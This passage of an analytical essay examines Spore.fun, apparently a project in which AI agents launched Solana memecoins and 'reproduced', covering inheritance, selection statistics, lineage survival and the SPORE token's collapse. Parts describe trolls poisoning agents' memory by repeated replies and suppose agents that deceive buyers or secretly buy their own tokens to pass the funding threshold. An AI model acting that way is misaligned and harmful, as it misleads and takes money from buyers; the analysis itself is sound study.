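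Platforms can enforce such terms more easily than agents can. Virtuals was the first buyer of each new token, and it gave the tokens it bought, half of those in the pool, to people who had staked its currency. Blockworks' *How Solana is cutting MEV snipers out of token launches* describes an exchange that charges an extra fee on early trades, which falls to zero over six seconds. A Spore.fun agent that used Pump.fun's standard contract could choose when and how often to launch, but it couldn't change the terms of sale.

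### Whether this was an arms race

Hu and Rong call the sequence a co-evolutionary arms race of "predation, defense, counter-defense", and compare it with Tierra, where new attacks and defences arose through mutation. Spore.fun's developers wrote its defences as patches after they saw launches going wrong. Hu and Rong describe no agent that inherited a better defence and left more offspring because of it.

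They also report no change in the snipers' behaviour, only in the launch procedure. An arms race needs both sides to respond to each other. The stated problem with the seven-token scheme was that it penalised ordinary users, not that snipers had learned to beat it. In the wider market, engineers on both sides do seem to adapt, but that arms race requires no evolution among the agents. Pine Analytics found operators passing money through five to seven intermediate wallets before a snipe, which defeats tools that look for direct payments.

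Hu and Rong consider the patches crucial to the survival of later generations, but admit that each intervention arguably "dilutes the 'purity' of the open-ended evolutionary process". They also question whether agents that need constant protection by people are really evolving in the wild.

The defences could have evolved if the developers had put them in the settings file that a parent copied to its child. The number of candidate tokens, for example, could then have mutated, and lineages that lost less to snipers might have left more descendants. Tong's later plan came closer to this, with Adam's descendants launching on Pump.fun without protection from snipers and Eve's using rules that capped each person's contribution. Children would then have inherited their parent's launch method, although Tong had assigned a method to each lineage. Hu and Rong don't report later births separately for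 the two branches, so we can't tell from their figures which method left more offspring.

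## What offspring inherited and what varied

A Spore.fun child received a settings file from its parent in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. Hu and Rong list posting frequency, prompt style and liquidity thresholds among the settings that random mutation could change. They don't define the liquidity thresholds, which were presumably limits on the funds an agent kept available for trading in its token.

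Tong's essay says that agents pass on traits "such as personality and strategy", and Phala Network repeats the claim. A settings file can carry both in a limited sense. Its prompts describe the character the model should play, and values such as the posting rate amount to a simple strategy.

### What stayed the same in every agent

The agents all used the same language model, and nothing they did changed its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that its abilities depend on. A child therefore started with the same underlying abilities as its parent. If the makers had switched to a better model, every agent would have improved at once. Tong hoped that each generation would be "more complex, capable, and diverse than the last", but inheritance could achieve this only by passing on better instructions for the same model.

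*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that copy themselves, distinguishes copying an agent's personality from copying a model's weights. Copying weights is difficult for current models, partly because the files are large. A Spore.fun birth copied only the personality, which fits in a small text file.

Small random changes would make the agents differ only slowly, although in principle they could still differ widely, since a model prompted to tell jokes writes very differently from the same model prompted to analyse markets. Suppose each birth randomly raised or lowered the posting rate by about 10%. These changes partly cancel out, so the typical difference after n births is 10% × √n. The youngest recorded agent was in generation 5, four births from the founder, so its posting rate would typically have differed from the founder's by about 20%. The posts that Hu and Rong collected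 from the founder average about 140 a day, so this descendant might have posted 115 or 170 times a day. Even four increases in a row would have raised the rate by only 46%.

Mutations could have much larger effects in some older artificial-life systems. Adami explains in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* that the organisms' genomes determine the rules by which Avida updates them. An organism that happened to acquire code for a rewarded computation copied itself faster, and the code spread. None of the settings that Hu and Rong mention would have let a Spore.fun agent change how it reproduced or what counted as success.

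In 1991, Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, called simulations with "predefined genes, alleles [alternative versions of a gene], and fitness functions" dead ends, in a passage that *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) reproduces. Spore.fun's makers chose the test of success in advance and probably the list of settings too, although a prompt could contain any text. Ray wanted organisms to build their own offspring so that they could discover new ways to succeed. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* adds that this isn't enough unless new forms of interaction can also evolve. Spore.fun agents had an advantage over Tierra's programs here because they could talk to people about anything, but a child could inherit a new way of interacting only if it was in the settings file.

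Offspring can share a language model and still inherit different code. *Import AI 440* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Japanese company Sakana used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a competitive programming game from the 1980s. The programs changed as they adapted to a growing set of past opponents. Spore.fun's parents could similarly have rewritten their children's code, but in the documented cases the developers did the rewriting.

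### The missing record of mutations

Hu and Rong identify no mutations in the 13 births they count. They describe random mutation as part of the design, but when they recount what happened, they say only that the reproduction routine copied the parent's template. Phala claims on a customer page that "Mutation + selection drives AI diversity and resilience", but doesn't give a mutation rate or compare any parent's settings with its child's.

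Mutation apparently didn't always happen. In the only explicit statement about particular agents' genomes, Hu and Rong write that Adam and Eve "share identical genetic code". If the founder had randomly altered its file for each child, the two should have received different files. The developers may not have turned mutation on yet, or the founder may have altered its file once and used the result for both children. Either way, Adam and Eve had no inherited differences for selection to act on.

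The design includes random mutation, but the reported results don't document it. Someone with access to the settings files of the founder and its 13 descendants could compare them to determine how much the agents varied.

### How Adam and Eve diverged

Adam and Eve started with identical files but soon disagreed about how to design their offspring. A developer suggested inserting "community DNA", which meant letting people help choose the children's traits. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children's bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea of designing its children with people.

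Tong then turned the two answers into rules for their descendants, in a post that he called "Adam left, Eve right". Hu and Rong summarise the rules:

| | Adam's descendants | Eve's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Token launch | Pump.fun, with no protection from snipers | AiPool, with a cap on each person's contribution |
| Proposals from people for the children's "DNA" | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Treasury | No fixed division mentioned | Fixed portions for trading liquidity, operating costs and the parent |
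| Aim | A few spectacular successes among many deaths | None stated |

ChainCatcher's *Phala Network founder* (2024) gives the figures for Eve's branch. Approved contributors would receive 65% of a new token's supply, in proportion to their payments. The new agent would keep 10% and its parent would get 5%, the same shares as under the original rules. The other 20% would go into a trading pool with SPORE, and the makers would destroy the claim on that pool so that nobody could withdraw its reserves.

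Proportional distribution would have dealt with snipers more directly than the earlier launch schemes, because contributors would gain nothing by paying a fraction of a second sooner. Pairing each new token with SPORE, the founder's token, would also have created demand for SPORE whenever people bought a grandchild's token in that pool. But these are differences in how the makers sold tokens, and an agent's settings file didn't need to include them.

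Hu and Rong attribute the disagreement between Adam and Eve to "two weeks of divergent social experience", but the dates rule this out. The Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported the disagreement on 26 December 2024. If the founder launched its token on the 23rd, which is more likely, Adam and Eve were less than three days old. If it launched on the 26th, as Hu and Rong write, the founder would have had to qualify and produce both children, and they would have had to disagree, all within a day.

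Tong wrote the rules no more than about eight days after the founder's launch. X builds the time of posting into each post's identifying number, which dates the post Hu and Rong cite to the morning of 31 December, Greenwich time. ChainCatcher reported the plan for Eve the same day. The two weeks may refer to a period that continued into January, but that can't explain an earlier disagreement.

### Cultural speciation or two samples

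Hu and Rong call the split "cultural speciation". They argue that because the two agents started from identical code, their different experiences must have made them diverge. They also say the two lineages lasted long enough to pass a persistence test, which researchers use to exclude short-lived novelties.

Speciation usually means that populations have diverged in ways their descendants keep. For this to be speciation, the attitude to human involvement would have to persist in the descendants. The survival of the lineages isn't evidence that it did, and Hu and Rong don't report what Adam's or Eve's children posted about human involvement.

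A simpler explanation starts with how language models write. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program usually picks among them at random, so the same input can produce different answers. If a model rejects a proposal with probability p, two independent copies disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

If a model rejects a proposal 30% of the time, two identical copies deciding independently will disagree 42% of the time. At a 10% rejection rate, they will still disagree 18% of the time. One disagreement between clones is therefore weak evidence that either has changed.

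Adam and Eve also had different inputs. Each had its own stored conversations, and their names suggest familiar roles that a language model could easily play. Hu and Rong describe Adam's post as "unprompted", but they also present it as a response to the developer's proposal, so the proposal was probably in the model's input.

Researchers could separate these explanations by starting many copies from the original file, giving half Adam's stored conversations and the other half Eve's, and putting the same proposal to all of them. If the copies with Adam's conversations rejected it much more often, experience would explain at least part of the split. Swapping the names would then test whether they mattered too. Hu and Rong had only one answer from each agent, which isn't enough to distinguish experience from chance.

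They also describe the episode as "emergent self-determination", although they say they don't mean to imply that the agents had intent. Without intent, the episode consists of one model producing two different outputs and a developer, Tong, then deciding to give each branch its own rules. That decision could make the difference last for generations even if neither agent would have given the same answer again.

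### Memory as a second channel

Memory could still have affected the agents' evolution in other ways. Hu and Rong argue that, because all the agents shared a model, memory was the only part of them that outside events could directly change. According to the developers, an agent stored every mention, reply and quotation it received and drew on them when it wrote something new. These exchanges could therefore influence what the agent wrote without changing the model's weights.

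Hu and Rong don't report that any parent passed memories to its child. They describe a reproduction routine that copied the settings file, which is separate from the stored conversations. On the published evidence, memory shaped only the agent that formed it, so it was a kind of learning during an agent's life rather than a channel of inheritance. Hu and Rong connect this separation to artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor's hypothesis that continued novelty requires a rich flow of information between generations. Memories that a parent doesn't pass on can't supply that flow.

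The makers could have had each parent add a summary of its experience to its child's prompts. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired traits, which is rare in animals but common in human culture. It would satisfy the heredity condition for natural selection as long as children came to resemble their own parents more than other agents.

Agents posted in public, so a parent could still influence its child, though more weakly. If the two replied to each other on X, the parent's phrases would enter the child's memory. But the phrases of strangers and rival agents would enter it too, so there is little reason to expect a child to resemble its own parent most.

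Anyone on X could also add to an agent's memory by replying to it. Trolls discovered that if they repeated an insulting phrase often enough, the agent began to use it too. Repetition probably worked because it increased the share of stored messages that contained the phrase. If a program picked five stored messages at random for each post, and a tenth of all stored messages contained the phrase, at least one of the five would contain it 41% of the time. If trolls raised the share to three-tenths, that would rise to 83%. Real systems usually favour messages related to the current topic, so the actual figures would differ, but flooding the memory still makes the phrase more likely to be picked.

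Hu and Rong warn that such memory poisoning could derail an agent's evolution. If memories stayed with the parent, poisoning could affect its descendants only indirectly, for example by putting off buyers of its token. A design that passed memories to children would also pass on the damage.

### Voting on a child's DNA

People could change an agent's descendants more deliberately by voting on proposals. Chaffer and colleagues present voting by the parent's token holders as a general rule of Spore.fun, but under the plan Tong had announced three days earlier, only Eve's branch would accept such proposals.

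Phala later proposed encrypted voting based on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Each voter encrypts a yes or a no, the system adds up the encrypted votes, and a sealed machine decrypts only the total. The plan would also hide how many tokens each voter had staked, but large holders could still have more influence.

Phala doesn't report the outcome of any vote on a child's traits, and neither do Chaffer and colleagues or Hu and Rong. If any votes took place, they could have produced much more variation than small random mutations, because voters could replace an entire prompt in one birth.

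But voting would also have weakened heredity, because a child would resemble its parent only as far as the voters wanted. Siblings might still be alike if the same people voted on both. Over several generations, even that source of resemblance could fade, because each new parent has its own token and therefore its own voters, who can sell and leave at any time.

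## What the token market selected for

Inherited differences matter to evolution only if they affect which agents reproduce. At Spore.fun, reproduction depended on people and bots buying tokens, which they did for their own reasons.

The makers expected the market to reward ability. Under the Ten Commandments, an agent had to create its own wealth, and only successful agents could reproduce. Chaffer and colleagues similarly write that the design "encourages efficiency and adaptability" because it removes underperforming agents. This assumes that good strategies earn money, so an agent with money probably has a good strategy.

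An agent qualified to reproduce when its token reached a valuation of $500,000, and Hu and Rong call the token's market performance the "sole proxy for fitness". Fees earned for useful work would have counted only if they led somebody to buy the token. An agent that only posted jokes would have qualified if enough people bought its token. 0xjs wrote in the first week that the selection pressure came from crypto users' attention and money and that the project was mainly a hype token.

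Buyers also had little reason to study an agent's strategy, since they could profit only by reselling its token. Marino and colleagues compare this trading to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants win by choosing the faces they expect other entrants to choose. Traders could think Adam was a useless agent and still buy its token if they expected others to want it.

### What Hu and Rong measured

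Hu and Rong's evidence consisted of the founder's posts from January to April 2025, Solana transactions, and two 60-minute developer interviews. The 946 original posts and 16,268 replies add up to 17,214, 18 fewer than the total they give, but the difference is too small to matter.

Hu and Rong read the posts for rhetoric, recurring memes and timing relative to events on the blockchain. The transaction records covered token launches, money flowing in, price changes and births. They chose to describe what happened rather than set a measure of success in advance. That is a reasonable way to study an unfamiliar system, but it can't show that a particular trait caused an agent to succeed. They say the data let them correlate survival and extinction with the agents' behaviour and market volatility, but they give no correlation figures.

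All the collected posts came from the founder, so they can't show whether agents that posted differently left different numbers of offspring. They also start in January, after the founder had qualified and produced Adam and Eve, so they don't cover the December days when it attracted the buyers who made its first births possible.

Some of the evidence came from the project's makers. Hu and Rong thank Marvin Tong and Shelven Zhou of Phala for insights and agent data. Anyone can check the transactions on Solana's public ledger, but explanations of why people bought depend much more on the developers' recollections.

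### Hype and the agents' own traits

One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted large speculative purchases almost as soon as they launched. Hu and Rong infer from the speed of this response that public attention can matter more to an agent's early prospects than its coded rules. They later make the stronger claim that hype was effectively a more powerful "fitness gradient" than any trait in the agents' initial design.

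The evidence supports the cautious version well. Buyers who arrived within moments of a launch can't have been responding to anything the child had done. They had only its name, its parent and the general excitement to go on. The stronger claim would require comparing the effect of hype with the effects of particular traits, which Hu and Rong don't do.

The term "fitness gradient" is also misleading here. In biology, it normally describes how reproductive success changes as a trait changes. Hype that raises every agent's valuation equally produces more births, but it doesn't select for anything because no agent gains an advantage over another.

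Ordinary Pump.fun tokens also tend to succeed or fail very quickly. Marino and colleagues examined 655,770 tokens created in September 2025, of which 4,338, or about one in 150, graduated from the bonding curve. Half of those graduated within 4.4 minutes. The founder posted about once every ten minutes, so an agent posting at that rate could have posted at most once in that time. Spore.fun's threshold was about six times higher than the graduation point, which left more time for an agent's posts to have an effect.

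The best predictor of graduation was the number of trades a token needed to reach a given amount of SOL. Tokens that got there through a few large purchases were much more likely to graduate than those that needed hundreds of small ones. This reflects the buyers' behaviour, and most of the tokens had no AI agent behind them.

Marino and colleagues tested whether some creators were reliably better at attracting buyers. They identified the 100 most successful creators in the first half of the month and followed their launches in the second half. Of these creators' 7,183 new tokens, 0.5% graduated, compared with 0.6% of all tokens, so past success gave a new launch no visible advantage.

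The creators' record did look better among tokens that were already most of the way to graduation. About 75% of theirs graduated, compared with 64% overall, but this is based on only 51 tokens. Each creator had also issued at least 50 tokens in two weeks, which left little time to build a following for any one of them. A persistent online character might do better. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that success in this market usually reflects a stable skill that offspring could inherit.

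### Separating selection from luck

Biologists have an exact way to describe how a population's average trait changes from one generation to the next. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it. In words, the change in the average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. In symbols,

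Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz).

Here z is the trait, such as the number of posts a day, and z̄ is its average. An agent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number for the parent generation, including agents that had no offspring. Δz is the offspring's trait minus the parent's, and E is the average over the parent generation.

The covariance term measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term measures transmission, and would capture a mutation process that tended to make every child post less than its parent. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it always holds. It cannot predict a change by itself, but it separates the part due to selection from the part due to transmission.

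The selection term can also be written as

Cov(w, z) = β · Var(z),

where β is the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait, and Var(z) is how much the trait varies. If the trait doesn't vary, the selection term is zero, as it would have been for any setting in Adam's and Eve's identical files.

The following example is invented. Agent A posts 200 times a day and agent B posts 100 times, for an average of 150. A leaves three offspring and B leaves one, so A's relative fitness is 1.5 and B's is 0.5. Each child posts exactly as often as its parent, which makes the transmission term zero. The selection term is

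Cov(w, z) = (1.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100) / 2 − 150 = 25.

The four children average 175 posts a day, 25 more than their parents' generation.

If A left more offspring because frequent posting attracts buyers, and would do so again under the same conditions, the rise of 25 is due to selection. But posting might have no effect on buyers, and a coin toss might have decided which agent launched during a market rally and which during a slump. In that case, A left three offspring because it got the rally. If the coin had landed the other way, B would have left three and A one, and the children would have averaged 125.

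| Why A left more offspring | Children's average posts per day | Expected change from 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent posting attracts buyers | 175 | +25 |
| A launched during a rally | 175 this time, but equally likely to have been 125 | 0 |

The average rose by 25 in both cases, so counting offspring once can't distinguish them. Gardner solves this by calculating w from an agent's expected number of offspring, averaged over all possible outcomes, instead of the number it happened to have. In the coin-toss case, both agents have two expected offspring, so their expected fitness is equal, the covariance is zero, and the rise of 25 is drift.

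The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* points out that drift, like selection, needs inherited variation, so neither could have favoured one of two identical files.

Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, treats each individual's fitness as a range of possible values, and notes that the direction of evolution depends on both the average and the spread of those values. Adam's branch aimed for a few very large successes among many deaths, so even if Adam's and Eve's descendants had the same expected number of offspring, the difference in risk could affect which branch came to dominate.

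### Other reasons a Spore.fun agent might reproduce

Launch dates mattered at least as much for the real agents as for the invented ones. Mancino found that Pump.fun's daily users rose from about 60,000 in early October 2024 to peaks of 260,000 in November and 224,000 in December. The founder, Adam and Eve all launched at the end of this boom. Hu and Rong refer to a later "meme-coin winter". An agent launched then could easily have left fewer offspring than an earlier one with worse settings.

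A parent's fame could also help its children. Adam and Eve were the first offspring of an agent that already had thousands of token holders, and later agents had less prominent parents. Lewontin's definition leaves the mechanism of inheritance open, so fame passed from parent to child could count as inherited. In that case, the market would have selected for family connections, and a lineage could prosper without its members becoming more capable.

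Sniping could also help or hurt an agent's chances of success. The developers changed the launch procedure twice in response, so an agent's chances also depended on when it was born, regardless of its settings.

### Why 14 agents are too few

Spore.fun produced 14 agents, including the founder. In a population this small, chance would probably have hidden all but very strong selection. Suppose all 14 belonged to one generation, their posting rates typically differed from the average by 14 posts a day, and an agent that made 14 more posts a day than average left 20% more offspring. By the formula above, selection would raise the average by 20% of 14, or 2.8 posts a day.

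If posting had no effect and each agent's number of offspring varied randomly around one, as counts of independent chance events do, the average would still typically move up or down by about 14 / √14, or 3.7 posts a day. That is larger than the effect of fairly strong selection. With 1,400 agents, the random change would shrink to about 0.4 posts a day, and the effect of selection would be easy to see.

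Even a perfect pattern in the real records could be a coincidence. At least four of the 14 agents must have reproduced, because the lineage reached a fifth generation. If exactly four did, and some setting was high in half of the agents and low in the other half, the four parents would all be high or all be low 7% of the time by chance. A researcher who checked ten unrelated settings would have about an even chance of finding at least one such pattern.

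These calculations overstate the evidence by treating the agents as independent. All the agents descended from one founder, and a mutation in Adam's file could have reached all of Adam's descendants. Those descendants would also have shared Adam's reputation and the launch rules that Tong planned for the branch. Any of these factors could have been the reason if Adam's descendants had left more offspring than Eve's. For many questions, the effective sample size is therefore closer to two branches than to 14 agents.

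Biologists have had similar trouble with far larger populations. In the 1950s they argued over whether selection or drift explained the shell colours of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maxime Lamotte found evidence of drift by comparing many populations of different sizes. The small ones differed from one another more than the large ones did, as drift predicts. Spore.fun ran only once, so there are no other populations to compare it with.

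### Data that could separate the causes

The settings files of all the agents would show how much the agents differed and how closely children resembled their parents. These files and a count of each agent's children would supply every term in Price's equation. The total number of births in each generation isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many children each agent had.

Those records would give the realised covariance but not its cause. To find the cause, the makers would also have needed control tokens, launched at the same times with the same publicity but with no agent posting on their behalf. If the controls reached $500,000 as often as the agents' tokens, the agents' behaviour probably made little difference. The tokens that Marino and colleagues studied are a useful baseline for the wider market, but they didn't have Spore.fun's publicity and came nine months later.

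A better experiment would create many agents with different settings and launch them at random times, so that agents with a particular setting would not all launch during a boom. At 10 SOL per birth, 100 launches would have cost about $200,000 at late-December prices. People would also have lost money on tokens issued purely for comparison. Hu and Rong already question whether Spore.fun's buyers received adequate warning of the risks, and a controlled trial would make that problem worse. Experimenters could use simulated traders instead, but would lose the unpredictable human market that made Spore.fun interesting.

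### Whether an open market kept novelty going

Hu and Rong hypothesize that an open environment could sustain evolution where Tierra and Avida had stalled. In support, they argue that the token economy continuously expands the "adjacent possible", the new forms one step away from existing ones. They also cite David Ackley and Trent Small's work on "indefinite scalability" to support the view that outside shocks are essential.

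A market for attention could also strengthen their case by rewarding novelty. People tire of jokes they have heard before, so buyers may favor an agent that differs from its predecessors. Memecoin traders could therefore encourage novelty better than an environment that rewards the same solution every time.

To show open-ended evolution, researchers would need to find that new inherited strategies kept appearing and spreading, not only that the market kept changing. Hu and Rong don't count new strategies over time. Their examples are the disagreement between Adam and Eve, which chance could explain, and the launch defences, which the developers wrote.

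Hu and Rong also say that the two branches fit a measure that Mark Bedau and colleagues developed, which tracks how much of a population's evolutionary activity persists. Researchers who use this measure usually also run a "shadow" population with the same birth and death rates but randomly chosen parents. Activity counts as evidence of adaptation only if it exceeds the shadow's. Hu and Rong mention a version of this technique but don't report a shadow comparison for Spore.fun.

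The paper on Spore.fun describes the agents' behaviour as pointing towards "an incipient form" of open-ended evolution, but doesn't claim that this run achieved it. It calls the project a "pioneering, if cautionary, tale". By May 2025 only the founding agent was alive, so there was no longer a population to evolve. The paper's hypothesis about open environments may still be right, but Spore.fun ended too soon and involved too few agents to test it.

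### What stronger selection would favour

The $500,000 rule would have more chance to shape the agents in a larger population with more varied settings and many more generations. It would favour any inherited trait that made people buy the token before the deadline. Useful work would help only if buyers cared about it. More direct ways to attract buyers would include replying to accounts with large followings, promising gains, starting public feuds and launching during rallies.

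The rule also didn't depend on what happened to buyers afterwards. An agent that misled people would qualify at the same valuation as one that persuaded them honestly. Deception would therefore spread if it raised more money and offspring inherited it. Buyers could slow this by avoiding agents whose earlier claims had proved false, which would be easier when they could check those claims on the public ledger.

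An agent with enough SOL could cross the threshold without persuading anyone, by secretly buying its own token through other wallets to push up the valuation for a moment. If its settings file contained instructions for doing this, its children would inherit the method. A rule based on customers' payments for completed work would favour different abilities, as long as agents couldn't pose as their own customers.

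Selection could still be slow. If the advantage were the same as in the earlier illustration, the average posting rate would rise by about 2% per generation, doubling in roughly 35 generations. Larger mutations would speed this up by giving buyers more variety. A trick might also stop working once many agents used it, because traders would recognise it or lose interest.

Hu and Rong don't report that any Spore.fun descendant inherited a more persuasive style or a greater willingness to deceive, or that such a trait led to more offspring. The founder's heavy use of replies suited finding buyers, but people had built the founder, so selection didn't produce its habits.

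## How long the lineages lasted

Spore.fun's agents produced 13 offspring, all of which were gone within five months of the launch. In the only published census, Hu and Rong count two children of the founder, six grandchildren, four great-grandchildren and one great-great-grandchild. By 18 May 2025 only the founder was alive.

Solana Compass' *Spore* (2026), an entry in a directory of Solana projects, repeats these counts and says each generation was smaller than the last. That is true only from generation 4 onwards, since the family tripled in size between generations 2 and 3 before it collapsed.

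### Dates of birth and death

The directory entry also reports that on 24 December 2024, Tong announced that SPORE holders were receiving Adam's and Eve's tokens for free. The founder's own token therefore can't have launched on 26 December, the date Hu and Rong give, unless Tong was describing tokens that didn't exist yet. The founder more likely launched on the morning of the 23rd, in which case it had its children within about two days.

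| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | Likeliest date of the founder's launch | Amaral |
| 24 December 2024 | Tong announces the distribution of Adam's and Eve's tokens | Solana Compass |
| About six days after launch | Three agents exist and four more are in preparation | 0xjs |
| 31 December 2024 | Tong announces new launch rules for Eve's offspring | ChainCatcher |
| By 18 May 2025 | Births have stopped at generation 5, and only the founder is alive | Hu and Rong |
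| 24 January 2026 | The founder's last known post on X | Solana Compass |
| 18 October 2026 | The Spore.fun site still loads, but its counters are blank | Solana Compass |

Nobody has published when any of the 13 offspring died. Adam and Eve could have lived for at most about 145 days, and the limit is shorter for their descendants. Hu and Rong place the struggle with snipers, including all three launch schemes, within a single quarter, so most of the births probably happened by the end of March.

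Solana's ledger could fill many of these gaps. It shows when each child's token first appeared, which gives a date of birth. It also shows the date of the last payment from each child's wallet, after which there is no sign that the child was still buying computing.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of offspring per agent. For a single generation, it is the size of the next generation divided by the size of this one.

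| Generation | Agents | Offspring | Reproduction number | Agents that reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the counts, because each child has one parent. Between four and eight of the 14 agents reproduced.

Averaged over the whole family, the reproduction number is 13/14, or 0.93. This average is almost useless for judging the agents' chances. Any family of N agents with one founder has N − 1 births, so once births stop, the average is always slightly below one, however long the family lasted.

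Conditions probably got worse, since Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter", but the family tree alone is too small to show it. The numbers could have fallen even if every agent had the same chance of success, because any lineage that dies out ends with a generation that leaves no offspring.

They attribute the end of the births to "external pressures". The funding threshold can't have been what stopped the founder, because its token was worth $1.1 million on 18 May 2025, more than twice what it needed to reproduce, and it still had only the two children from December. The developers may have limited each parent to two children, or they may have stopped launching children by then. Either way, the developers could have ended the births while an agent still met the funding threshold.

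### When a lineage can grow

Mathematicians call the simplest model of such a family a branching process. Suppose each agent reaches the funding threshold with probability p. If it succeeds, it leaves k offspring, and if it fails, it leaves none. The reproduction number is then

R = p · k.

On average, each generation is R times the size of the one before, so a lineage can grow only if R is greater than one. If each successful agent has two offspring, more than half of all agents have to succeed for R to exceed one.

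Even that doesn't make a lineage safe. Let q be the chance that a lineage started by one agent eventually dies out. With k = 2, this happens if the agent fails, or if it succeeds and both of its children's lineages die out:

q = (1 − p) + p · q².

If p is one half or less, q = 1, so the lineage is certain to end. If p is larger, q = (1 − p)/p. At a success rate of 60%, R is 1.2 and lineages grow on average, but two out of three that start with a single founder still die out. Most of these end early, while they have only a few agents.

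If successful Spore.fun agents in generation 3 had two children each, two of the six succeeded, fewer than the three needed to keep the population from shrinking. In generation 4, only one of the four agents reproduced, and it had one child.

The model also treats each agent's fortunes as independent, but a slump in the memecoin market would hit all of them at once. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, a lineage can shrink even when R averages above 1. If R is 3 in a boom and 0.25 in the slump that follows, the average is about 1.6, but 100 agents become 300 and then 75. A lineage that depends on speculators therefore needs enough survivors or savings to get through slumps, however quickly it grows in booms.

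### The same model with ordinary tokens

Ordinary Pump.fun tokens succeed far too rarely to support a lineage under these rules. Marino and colleagues found that about one token in 151 completed its bonding curve in September 2025. With two children per success, agents that succeeded at that rate would have a reproduction number of 0.013. Mancino's late-2024 rate of under 2% would give less than 0.04.

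Completing the curve was also easier than meeting Spore.fun's threshold. Squiffs, in *AGIXT Token Surges to $100 Million Market Cap Hours From Launch*, reports that a token completed the curve at a valuation of $75,000 in January 2025, less than a sixth of the $500,000 that an agent needed. The success rate for ordinary tokens would therefore have been even lower under Spore.fun's rule.

A parent could make up for a low success rate by having more children. At one success in 151, it would need more than 151 children for its lineage to grow. Each birth cost 10 SOL, so 151 births would have cost about $300,000 at late-December prices. An agent that had only just qualified could have afforded only 12, even if it had sold its entire holding for $25,000, as in the earlier example. At 12 children per parent, a lineage could grow only if more than 8% of agents succeeded.

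At Marino and colleagues' rate, Spore.fun's Adam and Eve would have had about a 1.3% chance of producing any children between them, but they had six. Luck is a poor explanation for that. Their tokens must have had a much better start than most, as one would expect from the publicity around the project.

### Three kinds of death

An agent dies in the most literal sense when its program stops. This can happen because nobody has paid the server's rent, the agent follows its instruction to self-destruct, or a developer uses the kill switch. Proof from the sealed processor that the agent's code was still running would rule this out. Posts on X are weaker evidence, since X could suspend an account while the program kept running.

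A token dies when people stop buying it, but Solana still records who owns it, and the token's pool still quotes a price as long as anything remains in it. Neither the ledger nor the pool depends on the agent, so someone can trade the token years after its agent has stopped.

A project can also end when its developers stop maintaining it. Existing agents might keep running for a while, but nobody would repair a broken connection to X or write new defences against snipers. For Spore.fun, this would probably have stopped reproduction too, because the later launches depended heavily on the developers' changes.

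Hu and Rong describe only the founder as alive, but they don't say which of these they mean. They also give its token's valuation and its wallet balance, but neither shows that its program was running. Their posts from January to April are better evidence of that. They don't report whether the 13 offspring's programs had stopped, their tokens had collapsed, or both.

### What happened to the founder

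The founder kept posting for at least eight months after that census. When Solana Compass checked on 18 October 2026, the latest post was from 24 January 2026, about 13 months after the launch. The site's counters for living and breeding agents showed a dash instead of a number. A page for staking tokens listed no agents and held $0. Nobody had announced a shutdown.

The founder has very probably stopped, though its silence alone doesn't establish when or why. The date of its last post gives only a rough idea of how long it could support itself, because someone else may have been paying for the server by then. Regular payments from the founder's wallet to Phala would show that it was still covering its own costs.

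Directories can be slow to reflect such a change. The Grid's *Spore*, a profile in a database of cryptocurrency projects, still described the project as active and its platform as live in July 2026, six months after the last post.

The founder's long life is also evidence about the death rule, on which accounts conflict. According to Chaffer and colleagues, an agent died if its valuation fell below a set level. Mobula's *Spore*, a price page, records a low of $0.000489 per token on 26 June 2025, a valuation of $489,000. The founder kept posting for seven more months. If a minimum valuation existed, it must have been lower than the level needed to reproduce, or the developers didn't apply it to the founder.

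### The SPORE token after its peak

SPORE was worth about $0.04 in the first week, based on the $40 million valuation that 0xjs reported. By late November 2026, it had lost 99.85% of that value.

| Date | Price | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six days after launch | $0.04 | $40 million | 0xjs |
| 18 May 2025 | $0.0011 | $1.1 million | Hu and Rong |
| 12 July 2025 | $0.000561 | $561,000 | Mobula |
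| 9 May 2026 | $0.000149 | $149,000 | FXEmpire |
| 27 November 2026 | $0.0000616 | $61,600 | CoinMarketCap |

CoinMarketCap lists SPORE's peak price as $0.0809 on 1 January 2025, while Mobula lists it as $0.0534 on 6 January. The two sites may have taken prices from different exchanges or started recording on different days. On either figure, SPORE had lost about 98% or more of its peak value by the May census.

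Later price data support the May 2025 valuation. FXEmpire's *Spore (SPORE) Profile & Statistics* reported on 9 May 2026 that the token had fallen by 88.7% in a year. That implies a valuation of about $1.3 million in early May 2025, close to what Hu and Rong reported nine days later.

Almost all of the fall was specific to SPORE, or to memecoins like it. Measured in SOL, which the token trades against, SPORE's valuation fell from about 200,000 to about 860. The rest of the fall reflects the price of SOL, which was roughly $200 when Spore.fun began and $86.81 on 9 November 2026, according to FXEmpire's *Spore (SPORE)*.

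Trading volume is a better guide than price to how many buyers remained, although it depends on which exchanges a site counts. In July 2025, Mobula showed $824,091 of daily SPORE trading on centralised exchanges, which run their own order books, and only $5,011 on the blockchain. The first figure was larger than the total value of all SPORE tokens in existence. Centralised exchanges report their own volumes, and outsiders can't check these as they can check trades on a public ledger.

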